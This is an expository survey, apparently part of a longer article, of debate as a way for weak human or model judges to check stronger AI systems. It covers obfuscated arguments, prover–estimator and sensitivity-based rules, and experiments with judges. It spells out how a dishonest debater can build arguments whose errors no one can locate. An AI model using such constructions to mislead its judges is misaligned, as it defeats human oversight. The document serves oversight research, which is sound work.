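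The size of the training dataset matters because a model may have learned something only from a great many examples. A fluent speaker can tell at once that a phrase sounds wrong, but the only full justification may be all the sentences the speaker has heard. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe the same difficulty with human experts, who are often right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

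### Why the gap should be polynomial

The *extended Church–Turing thesis* holds that a Turing machine can imitate any realistic computing device with at most a polynomial slow-down. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, so a person can check each of its steps. If a network answers in t steps, then the number of steps in a checkable version of the same computation, T, should be at most some fixed power of t. This argument rules out a gap such as T = 2ᵗ, but it allows T = t¹⁰⁰ because the thesis puts no limit on the power.

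The thesis is a claim about the physical world, and quantum computers would probably violate it. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that Shor's algorithm could find a number's prime factors in polynomial time on a large quantum computer. No published method does this on an ordinary computer. Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so the exception doesn't affect them.

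A bigger problem is that checking every step would confirm only that the network gives a certain answer, not that the answer is right. A person could in principle redo every multiplication in a forward pass in about as many steps as the pass itself, but they would still need a reason to trust the weights. The thesis doesn't cover how long it would take to give one.

Suppose someone spends years compiling a table of the best move in every position of a board game. Looking up a move takes a few steps, and so does checking the lookup. But showing that the move is the best takes a search, which can grow exponentially with the number of moves left in the game. So the polynomial limit depends on the further assumption that people could break down whatever the network has learned into only polynomially many steps that they can judge.

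### A debate in several levels

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* turns this assumption into a mathematical model with two oracles. H stands for human judgement and D for the AI system's learned heuristics. Each oracle answers a question with "yes", "no" or "don't know". D can answer every question H can, and some that H can't. The model assumes that for every question to D, a longer program can reach the same answer using only H, and it limits how long that program can be.

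Suppose the AI system solves a problem in t steps, each of which may consult D, and that replacing one answer from D with human judgements takes another t steps. The full human-checkable record then has t² steps. If t is a million, that is 10¹². But the debaters might not need all of it:

1. The proposer writes out the t-step version, including D's answers.
2. The critic points to one answer that it says is wrong.
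3. The proposer writes out the t human-checkable steps behind that answer.
4. The critic points to one of those steps.
5. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

The proposer now writes only 2t steps, or two million. With more levels the saving grows, because each extra level adds t steps to the debate but multiplies the length of the full record by t. These are the figures for t = 1,000:

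| Levels | Steps in the debate | Steps in the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 billion |
| 4 | 4,000 | 10¹² |

This fails even in the version with two levels. If it worked, a short debate could settle questions whose full justification nobody could write out.

### An error that neither side can find

In the debate about the column, the critic found the wrong step by adding up the entries. With two levels, the critic has to rely on D to identify the wrong answer, and D may not be able to. A dishonest proposer can exploit this by building its argument from questions that D answers with "don't know" and writing "yes" or "no" anyway. Even if the critic can tell that one of these answers is false, it may not be able to tell which, so it would have to expand all t of them, which takes t² steps again.

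For example, a computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1 when n is an odd prime. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 can't be prime. A computer can do this calculation in about two dozen multiplications.

Now suppose a dishonest proposer claims that 8,051 is prime. It argues that no prime factor lies between 2 and 9, none between 10 and 19, and so on up to 8,050. Two of these roughly 800 claims are false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. With such a small number, the critic can find the factors by trial division. But if the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, the critic can quickly show that it isn't prime but has no practical way to tell which interval contains a factor. The proposer makes its argument without knowing this either.

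An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error neither can locate. The critic's quick test for primes is a computational shortcut that shows a factor exists without searching for one, so it doesn't help the critic find the mistake in an argument based on a search. A network's learned heuristics could likewise strongly indicate that a conclusion is wrong without showing where the argument for it fails.

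Checking a thousand steps at random would almost never find one false claim among a million. The judge also can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden error, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, correct argument by insisting that it has a mistake somewhere. Whether or not there is an error, the judge sees a complicated argument, a proposer who stands by it and a critic who can't point to a faulty step.

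Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They think the factoring example would probably not fool a judge for long. An honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a gap in an ordinary proof, so the critic's failure to name the false interval is weak evidence that the argument is right. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

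They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, then "if A, then F" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.

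The proposer can split each of these claims again. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if the first claim is true, then A". Both claims are true when A is true, but when A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. If the original claim is false, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. The critic can only guess which one it is unless it can find out which of the chosen statements are true.

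Before this, theorists had hoped that debate would let a judge trust arguments exponentially longer than anything the debaters could write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can essentially only establish claims they could verify in full themselves. They allow for two exceptions. The judge might be able to trust an argument whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong, because random checks would find an error if there were that many. There might also be restricted kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find mistakes.

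It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would come up outside such constructed cases. In the discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant pointed out that factoring is unusual because a search that hasn't yet found a factor has produced almost nothing useful. When the task is to find the best plan, a critic with more time can usually expose a false claim by finding a better plan. Another participant thought that a liar would probably contradict itself fairly soon in a task like translation.

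### Whether factoring is still hard

The factoring example depends on the unproven belief that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly. A fast method would not settle whether P = NP, because the security of this kind of encryption rests on a different and simpler question, as Recht (2026) explains in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*.

As of early December 2026, the published evidence still supports the belief. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attempts to break RSA encryption, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. It was factored in September with a faster implementation of a known method. Factoring a number with 2,048 binary digits, a common size for encryption keys, would be about 35 billion times harder by the same method. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper ways to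 attack older keys of 1,024 binary digits, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 digits and more remain secure.

The doubt comes from unpublished results. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods, but they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised assuming that the weaknesses affect anything that uses RSA, which relies on factoring, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem.

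So factoring may be easier than the public record suggests, and nobody outside a small group knows by how much. A moderate speed-up could force everyone to replace their keys even if sufficiently large numbers remained impractical to factor.

If factoring turned out to be easy, the critic could find the false interval and the example would no longer work. But obfuscated arguments don't depend on factoring. The construction in formal logic needs only statements that neither debater can settle, and the physics arguments involved no cryptography.

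### Planted test problems

A critic that can't find the error might still be able to show that the proposer is bluffing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic pose a problem whose answer it already knows. In the factoring debate, the critic multiplies two primes, say 71 and 103, to get 7,313. It then asks a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate whether 7,313 has a prime factor between 70 and 79. If the copy says no, the critic can move the debate to this question and win by dividing 7,313 by 71.

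This works only if the critic can produce problems of the right kind together with their answers. The proposer must also be unable to tell a planted problem from a real one. Otherwise it could bluff about the real problem and admit that it has no answer to the planted one.

The critic can't always produce such problems. A *cryptographic hash function* scrambles its input into an output of fixed length, and nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output except by trying inputs one after another. Suppose the task is to find, for a given string x, a string w such that the two together hash to all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w in one step. But to plant a problem, the critic needs an x for which it already knows a suitable w, and finding even one such pair is as hard as the task itself. If the output has 40 binary digits, finding a pair takes about 10¹² attempts.

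A small change makes planting easy. Suppose the problem consists of x and a target output y, and the task is to find a w such that x and w together hash to y. The critic can then choose x and w at random and use their hash as y. Nobody who sees only x and y can tell that the critic started from the answer. The same trick works for some other well-known hard problems, where the critic is free to adjust the problem to fit an answer. For example, if the task is to find a large group of mutual acquaintances in a network, the critic can hide a group of its own choosing.

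Considering only kinds of question for which "yes" and "no" versions are about equally common may not rule out the bad cases, because the opposite of a question can be much harder to answer. In this test, the critic picks a question and a possible solution at random, then asks the question as it stands if the solution works and the opposite question if it doesn't. A computer can quickly determine whether there is a route between two towns that is shorter than a given length, but no known efficient method can determine in general whether there is a route longer than that length which never visits a town twice. An honest proposer could therefore fail the test while being right about every short route.

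Even where planting is possible, the proposer can answer "don't know" to every test. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the post, and one of the researchers agreed that the rules didn't address it. The judge would need some guarantee that the planted problems are about as hard as the real ones, so that failing the tests counts as evidence against the proposer's original claims. The researcher didn't know how to state such a guarantee usefully, but said the group had found a different set of rules with better properties.

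## Theory: debate rules designed for answers too long to check in full

A critic can often detect that an obfuscated argument contains an error but can't locate it, so it loses under the usual debate rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, without finding the error. Its opponent then has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

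### Probabilities instead of accusations

The side that defends an answer is the *prover*, and the other side is the *estimator*. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that this answer is right, and the prover earns that fraction of a small opening prize.
2. The prover divides its claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim. These can depend on one another, so the estimator can hold that exactly one sub-claim is false without saying which.
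4. The judge compares the estimator's earlier figure for the whole claim with what its new probabilities imply. The prover wins points in proportion to the gap if it has said correctly whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses them if it has the direction wrong.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the two sides settle up against this verdict in the same way.

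The estimator loses whatever the prover wins, and the stakes rise in every round.

Suppose a claim holds if most of nine studies support it, and all nine do. The prover says the claim holds, but a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of 10 per cent. To stay consistent, the estimator must then give probabilities for the studies under which there is no supporting majority 90 per cent of the time. Whenever there is no majority, at least five of the nine studies don't support the claim, so the average probability that a study doesn't support it must be at least 0.9 × 5/9, or 50 per cent. The prover picks a study that the estimator gave a 50 per cent or lower chance of supporting the claim, a person confirms that it does support it, and the estimator is wrong by at least 50 points. If the estimator instead gives accurate probabilities for the studies, they imply 100 per cent for the claim,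 90 points more than its original estimate.

If the stakes in this debate are 1, 1.8 and 3.24 points, the estimator saves 0.9 points of the opening prize by lying, but then loses at least 1.62 points whether it keeps up the lie or drops it.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with 100 sub-claims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can find it. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a probability of 99 per cent. These figures are consistent, so the prover can't profit from comparing them. If it picks a sub-claim and says that 99 per cent is too low, the sub-claim is true 99 times in 100, and the prover wins a hundredth of the stake each time. The other time it loses 99 hundredths, so on average it wins nothing.

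### What the theorem guarantees

The nine studies form a *stable decomposition*, in which small errors about the parts cause only limited errors about the whole. A decomposition has a stability factor of ρ if errors of at most e in the estimator's probability for each sub-claim cause an error of at most ρ × e in the probability they imply for the claim. For the nine studies, ρ is 9/5, or 1.8, which is why the stakes in the example grew by that factor. If the claim required all nine studies to hold, ρ would be 9, and the estimator could hide its 90-point error by being wrong about each study by only 10 points.

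Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's score in debates with d levels of splitting, where points are scaled so that the last round's stake is 1. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim, and that always splits with a factor of at most ρ, scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Against a good estimator, a prover that answers only a fraction of questions correctly scores at most that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small amount that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. An honest prover therefore scores higher. If the prover lacks answers to the sub-claims on at most 1 per cent of questions, and the splits are unstable on at most another 1 per cent, then a prover trained to equilibrium answers fewer than 5 per cent of questions wrongly. These figures come from a July 2026 revision, which corrects an error in the first version.

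Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still gains almost nothing on average. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' terms, stability is a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a good estimator exists when some sub-claims are too difficult for either side. The proof uses a procedure that starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. The next step is to find a test, built from the prover's strategy, that can tell these probabilities from the truth, and adjust the probabilities so that this test fails. This step repeats until no such test remains. Nobody could run the procedure in practice, because every adjustment uses the true answers. It shows that the estimator need not be much more powerful than the prover, but ordinary training would have to find such an estimator.

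The estimator's size is also a constraint, because the bound contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

The theorem has two further limits. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the right side may lose on a particular one. The equilibrium is also a weak kind, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response to it. A different prover may require a different estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover during training, so that the prover always faces an estimator adapted to its latest strategy.

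### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limits with simpler rules, under which the critic no longer estimates anything. The critic looks at how the proposer's argument is built, and either objects that it would take too few errors to overturn it or checks a part at random.

One example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26 per cent, of picking a paper that does not support the claim. After eleven such checks, the chance of having found none is below 5 per cent.

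If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper means there is no majority. Checking one of the 50 at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, the critic doesn't have to do this, because the proposer loses if the critic shows that the argument is this fragile.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds a false one | ρ |
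|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Here ρ is one divided by the chance in the third column. It is also the stability factor from prover–estimator debate, which complexity theorists already called *fractional block sensitivity*. To calculate ρ for any argument, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

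The critic also uses the weights to choose what to check. Suppose a conclusion needs one large trial to be sound and at least two of three small surveys to agree with it, and the proposer claims that the trial is sound and all three surveys agree. The trial gets a weight of 1, because an error there is enough to make the conclusion fail, and each survey gets 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, so the critic checks the trial 40 per cent of the time and each survey 20 per cent. If the conclusion is wrong, either the trial is unsound or at least two surveys disagree, so the critic has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking an error.

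A full debate repeats this at every level:

1. The proposer splits the current claim into q sub-claims and gives an answer to each. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into the answer it is defending.
2. The critic calculates ρ for the split. If it exceeds an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic draws a sub-claim at random according to the weights, and that becomes the current claim.
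4. After d levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer matches the verdict.

If the proposer's original answer is wrong, each draw lands on another wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so a debate exposes the proposer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. About ρᵈ debates are therefore enough for a good chance of catching it, and three times as many catch it 95 per cent of the time. Reading the whole argument would mean judging qᵈ sub-claims. With splits into 99 parts, the numbers are:

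| Levels | Sub-claims at the bottom of the full argument | ρᵈ for ρ = 4 | ρᵈ for ρ = 10 | ρᵈ for ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 96 million | 256 | 10,000 | 6.25 million |
| 6 | 9.4 × 10¹¹ | 4,096 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

With ρ = 4, about 12,000 debates could thus settle a question whose full justification has almost 10¹² parts. That length is about 4,096 to the power of 3.3, so these rules can handle a polynomial gap of that kind. For a gap of T = t¹⁰⁰, however, keeping the number of debates near t would require ρ to be about 1.05, which means a conclusion would have to survive unless about 95 of its 99 supports were false.

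The critic only has to understand how the sub-claims combine and never needs to know which are true, so the proposer gains nothing by choosing sub-claims that are hard to settle. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for each side whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not just on average. The honest proposer must still be able to answer every sub-claim it puts forward, as in prover–estimator debate.

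Human error is a bigger problem in practice than in the theorem's model, where people's verdicts are fixed and predictable. A dishonest proposer with ρ = 4 and six levels might lose only one debate in 4,096. If people depart from their usual verdict on one question in a thousand, an honest proposer will lose by accident more often than this dishonest one loses. The judge would have to put each final question to several people, which takes more of people's time.

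### Why no other rules can do better

Li and colleagues also show that about ρᵈ human verdicts are necessary. Suppose someone checks the claim about 50 of 99 papers by asking about ten of them, in any order and by any method. The 50 papers have, on average, at most a one in five chance of being among the ten, so at least one of them has no more than that chance. If that paper alone is false, there is no longer a majority, but at least 80 per cent of the time the checker sees exactly what they would have seen if the claim were true.

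The general proof applies the same reasoning to a whole tree of sub-claims. Suppose the tree has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. If a checker uses m verdicts, its probability of accepting a true claim can exceed its probability of accepting a suitably chosen false one by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, it needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ verdicts, which is about 3,700 when ρ = 4 and d = 6. This holds even if the checker can read the entire tree and has help from an honest critic.

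The count includes verdicts that the critic only predicts, so the 2023 debates, in which a person was asked one question, don't contradict the result.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so any pattern of answers is possible until someone asks the human. It also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. The proof applies to a given tree, and a different argument for the same conclusion might have a lower ρ and need fewer checks.

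### Checking a single AI system

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, and at least one must have an incentive to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when a weak checker can do without the second system. No method can remove the need for it in every computation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, and the answers follow no pattern, the checker has to look at all of them.

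The main positive result covers *robust* computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The AI system carries out the computation and records each question to the oracle with its answer. It then sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record. This commits the system to every entry, because changing one later would make the fingerprint no longer match. Next, the system uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that it knows a record with this fingerprint in which all the ordinary steps are right and the output is as stated. To check the oracle's answers, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the system to reveal them, and puts those questions to people.

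If ε is 1 per cent, the checker picks 200 entries. If more than 1 per cent of the record is wrong, the chance that all 200 look correct is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and repeating the procedure lowers it quickly. The checker picks 200 entries whether the record has ten thousand questions or a billion. A version without cryptography also works against a cheater with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds, more questions and more of the checker's time.

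In the other case that Chen and colleagues solve, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million inputs, so a checker that tests one input picked at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities will almost certainly expose a false polynomial. The AI system therefore encodes its list of questions as one polynomial and its list of answers as another, and the checker needs to consult the oracle only once. This method suits a database, which a computer can rewrite as a polynomial. It is hard to see how it could apply to a person, who can judge real questions but not a point halfway between two of them.

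Li and colleagues note that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, in which ρ is at most about 1/ε. The two approaches differ in who must do the work. Chen and colleagues' method has the AI system run the entire computation, so it helps when the system can run all T steps but people can't check them all. A network with a learned shortcut may be unable to run those steps. Chen and colleagues list a related open problem, in which the checker has no description of the computation to be done.

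### Whether the answers have stable arguments

All of these methods need arguments that still hold when a few of their claims are wrong, and some questions have no such arguments. In the column where 530 of the 1,024 entries are +1, a proposer can show that the total is positive by listing the 530. At least 18 of them must be false for the conclusion to fail, so ρ is about 29. But to show that the number of +1 entries is even, the proposer has to be right about all 1,024, because a single error changes the answer. Splitting the column into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help, because each split into two has a ρ of 2, and ten levels multiply to 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024.

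Chess arguments are fragile in the same way. To prove that White wins by force, the proposer needs only one good move for White at each turn, but it must answer every possible reply by Black. One overlooked reply refutes the argument, so if Black has 30 replies, ρ is 30. Three moves by each side lead to 27,000 lines, and checking lines at random takes as much work as reading them all.

The argument for optimism is that much of what people want to know rests on evidence, not on chains of deduction. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe sub-claims as pieces of evidence, enough of which have to hold up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists who combine many studies already test whether their conclusion depends on any one study by leaving out each in turn. They also prove that an unstable argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence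 supports each basic claim. They use John von Neumann's old method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which takes a majority vote over several copies.

If eleven independent pieces of evidence each point the wrong way 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all eleven depend on the same data set and are wrong together, the figure is still 10 per cent. The debate doesn't check independence, so a dishonest prover could present one piece of evidence eleven times in different forms. A mistake about independence therefore affects safety as well as usefulness. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider it an open question whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

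Chen and colleagues suggest that stability could also come from asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, and taking the majority answer. This removes accidental errors but not shared ones. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people consistently find gloomy claims improbable. Irving called this a big issue and replied that systematic bias can make the whole scheme unsafe even if the debate adds no errors of its own.

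### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work on prover–estimator debate but thought it should hardly change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes wrote that the rules don't solve the original examples, and had always seen the difficulty as stopping dishonest provers without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and easily overturned.

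Barnes compared the factoring argument with a proof that a quick test for primes works. Both are long and fail if a single step is false. But debaters who understand the mathematics of the test can tell quickly whether a proposed step in the proof is right, while nobody can tell which interval contains a factor. Good rules would accept the proof and reject the factoring argument. Prover–estimator debate can't distinguish them, because its rules depend only on how the steps combine.

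Barnes was commenting on the first version of the paper, which required the error in the whole to be smaller than the largest error in any part. That stricter condition ruled out every argument in which errors accumulate. The current condition allows such arguments, but if all q steps must hold, ρ equals q, and the debate takes as much work as reading everything. Li and colleagues' rules cover the same class of problems, so the objection applies to them too.

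Irving agreed with Barnes. The post itself says the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving planned to run more debates with human participants and build sets of questions that probe for obfuscation, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, thought the result should matter more to people who hadn't realised that the difficulty lay only in protecting honest arguments.

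Both sides accept that obfuscation may be rare. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any examples of translation. The model may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument for its translation.

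Pfau proposed a test that falls between the two kinds of question. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether the proof uses another specific theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test.

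### What the lower bound leaves open

No rules can beat ρᵈ as long as human judgement is a black box, so better rules must use some knowledge of how people judge or what the debaters understand. The older methods for verifying a single powerful system look inside the computation and rewrite it as algebra. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because someone would have to be able to read the code behind that judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

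The critic could also use its own abilities. In Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can solve the same problems as the proposer but makes no use of this. Barnes's proof example suggests how it might, since a debater that recognises a false step on sight doesn't need to sample. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a critic that learns about human verdicts only by asking for them. Nobody has yet turned the idea into rules that also stop a dishonest debater from exploiting the steps its opponent can't judge.

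Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead requiring a proof that a computer can check in full for mathematical sub-claims, which depend on every step, and using debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would work if the questions people care about separate cleanly into these two kinds, which the researchers call an optimistic hope.

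## Experiments with people and weaker models as checkers

Debate theory treats a human judge's verdict as a fixed answer to a small question. Real judges can lose concentration or start from a wrong belief, so researchers have also tested what people and weaker AI systems can check.

### People debating physics

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments in 2020 while testing debate on people. Two debaters who knew physics argued for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

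One of the questions is how the water level changes when floating icebergs melt, depending on what is frozen inside them. A physicist can answer it quickly, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. In fresh water, 900 kg of ice with an air bubble inside displaces 900 litres and melts into 900 litres, so the level stays the same. If the iceberg also carries 79 kg of iron, it displaces another 79 litres while it floats. Once the ice melts, the iron sinks and displaces only 10 litres, so the level falls.

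A judge who doesn't know this principle needs a longer argument, and a dishonest debater can exploit its wording. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 about a debater who used "the iceberg" to mean both the ice and the bubble in one place and the ice alone in another. The researchers' remedy was to question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later debate and so can't tell which meaning will be convenient. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead.

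The researchers found no remedy for long arguments with a hidden error. Dishonest debaters built these arguments from sub-claims that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true, the same pattern as in formal logic. In an example about a ball on a string, one reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities were no more informative than those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

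Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 sub-questions each before they were half complete. The debaters' answers to the last sub-questions differed by at most about four percentage points (96 per cent against nearly 100). A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of an answer to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect.

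The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The researchers had written several such arguments and thought they looked hard to refute, but they had not robustly shown that the method works.

The debaters were people, so the study demonstrates the checking problem but not a learned shortcut in a network. But experts can also rely on learned intuitions that are hard to check. Barnes explained in a comment that an expert may distrust an argument only because, after many physics problems, that approach feels messy. The expert can't pass this experience on to a judge during a debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that machine learning experiments or theory would probably work better than more human debates for finding out when such intuitions can be trusted.

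### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In most debate trials between 2022 and 2024, the judge was instead handicapped by having to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

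Judges did better with longer debates. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges, and the judges were right 84 per cent of the time. They were right 74 per cent of the time with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time and people 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

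The judges in these trials lacked information, not computing power. Reading the story would have removed the problem, and a quotation from it can settle a question at once. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested models on tasks without a hidden text, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges gave more accurate verdicts after the debaters were trained, which an earlier attempt had failed to achieve.

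### A critic that points to a checkable error

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) shows more clearly when a critic helps a weak judge that can see everything. The trial used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. Debate was compared with consultancy, which had no critic and let the proposer defend its own answer rather than an assigned one.

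The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 75 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 43 per cent. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had done its own checking:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
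|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Both conditions held or both failed in every pair, so the results can't show whether one alone would be enough. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to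 7.3 points.

The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which the critic helped. The task was to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The subtree of the top point contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the sum is at least 2n − 1. The proposed program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave the example n = 3, s = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

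In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that relied on a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, macro-F1 did not change measurably in the pairs that had gained, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. This makes sense for this kind of task, because one failing input proves that a program is wrong, and a judge who has checked it needs nothing more from the critic. A critic facing an obfuscated argument has no such input to offer.

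In pilot debates on mathematics, models often gave the right final answer with working that made no sense, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. A critic could expose a real error in the working without casting doubt on the answer. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the models had not reached their answers through the written reasoning. A debate about the written steps therefore can't check the computation inside the network that produced the answer.

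### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on people judging subjects they knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

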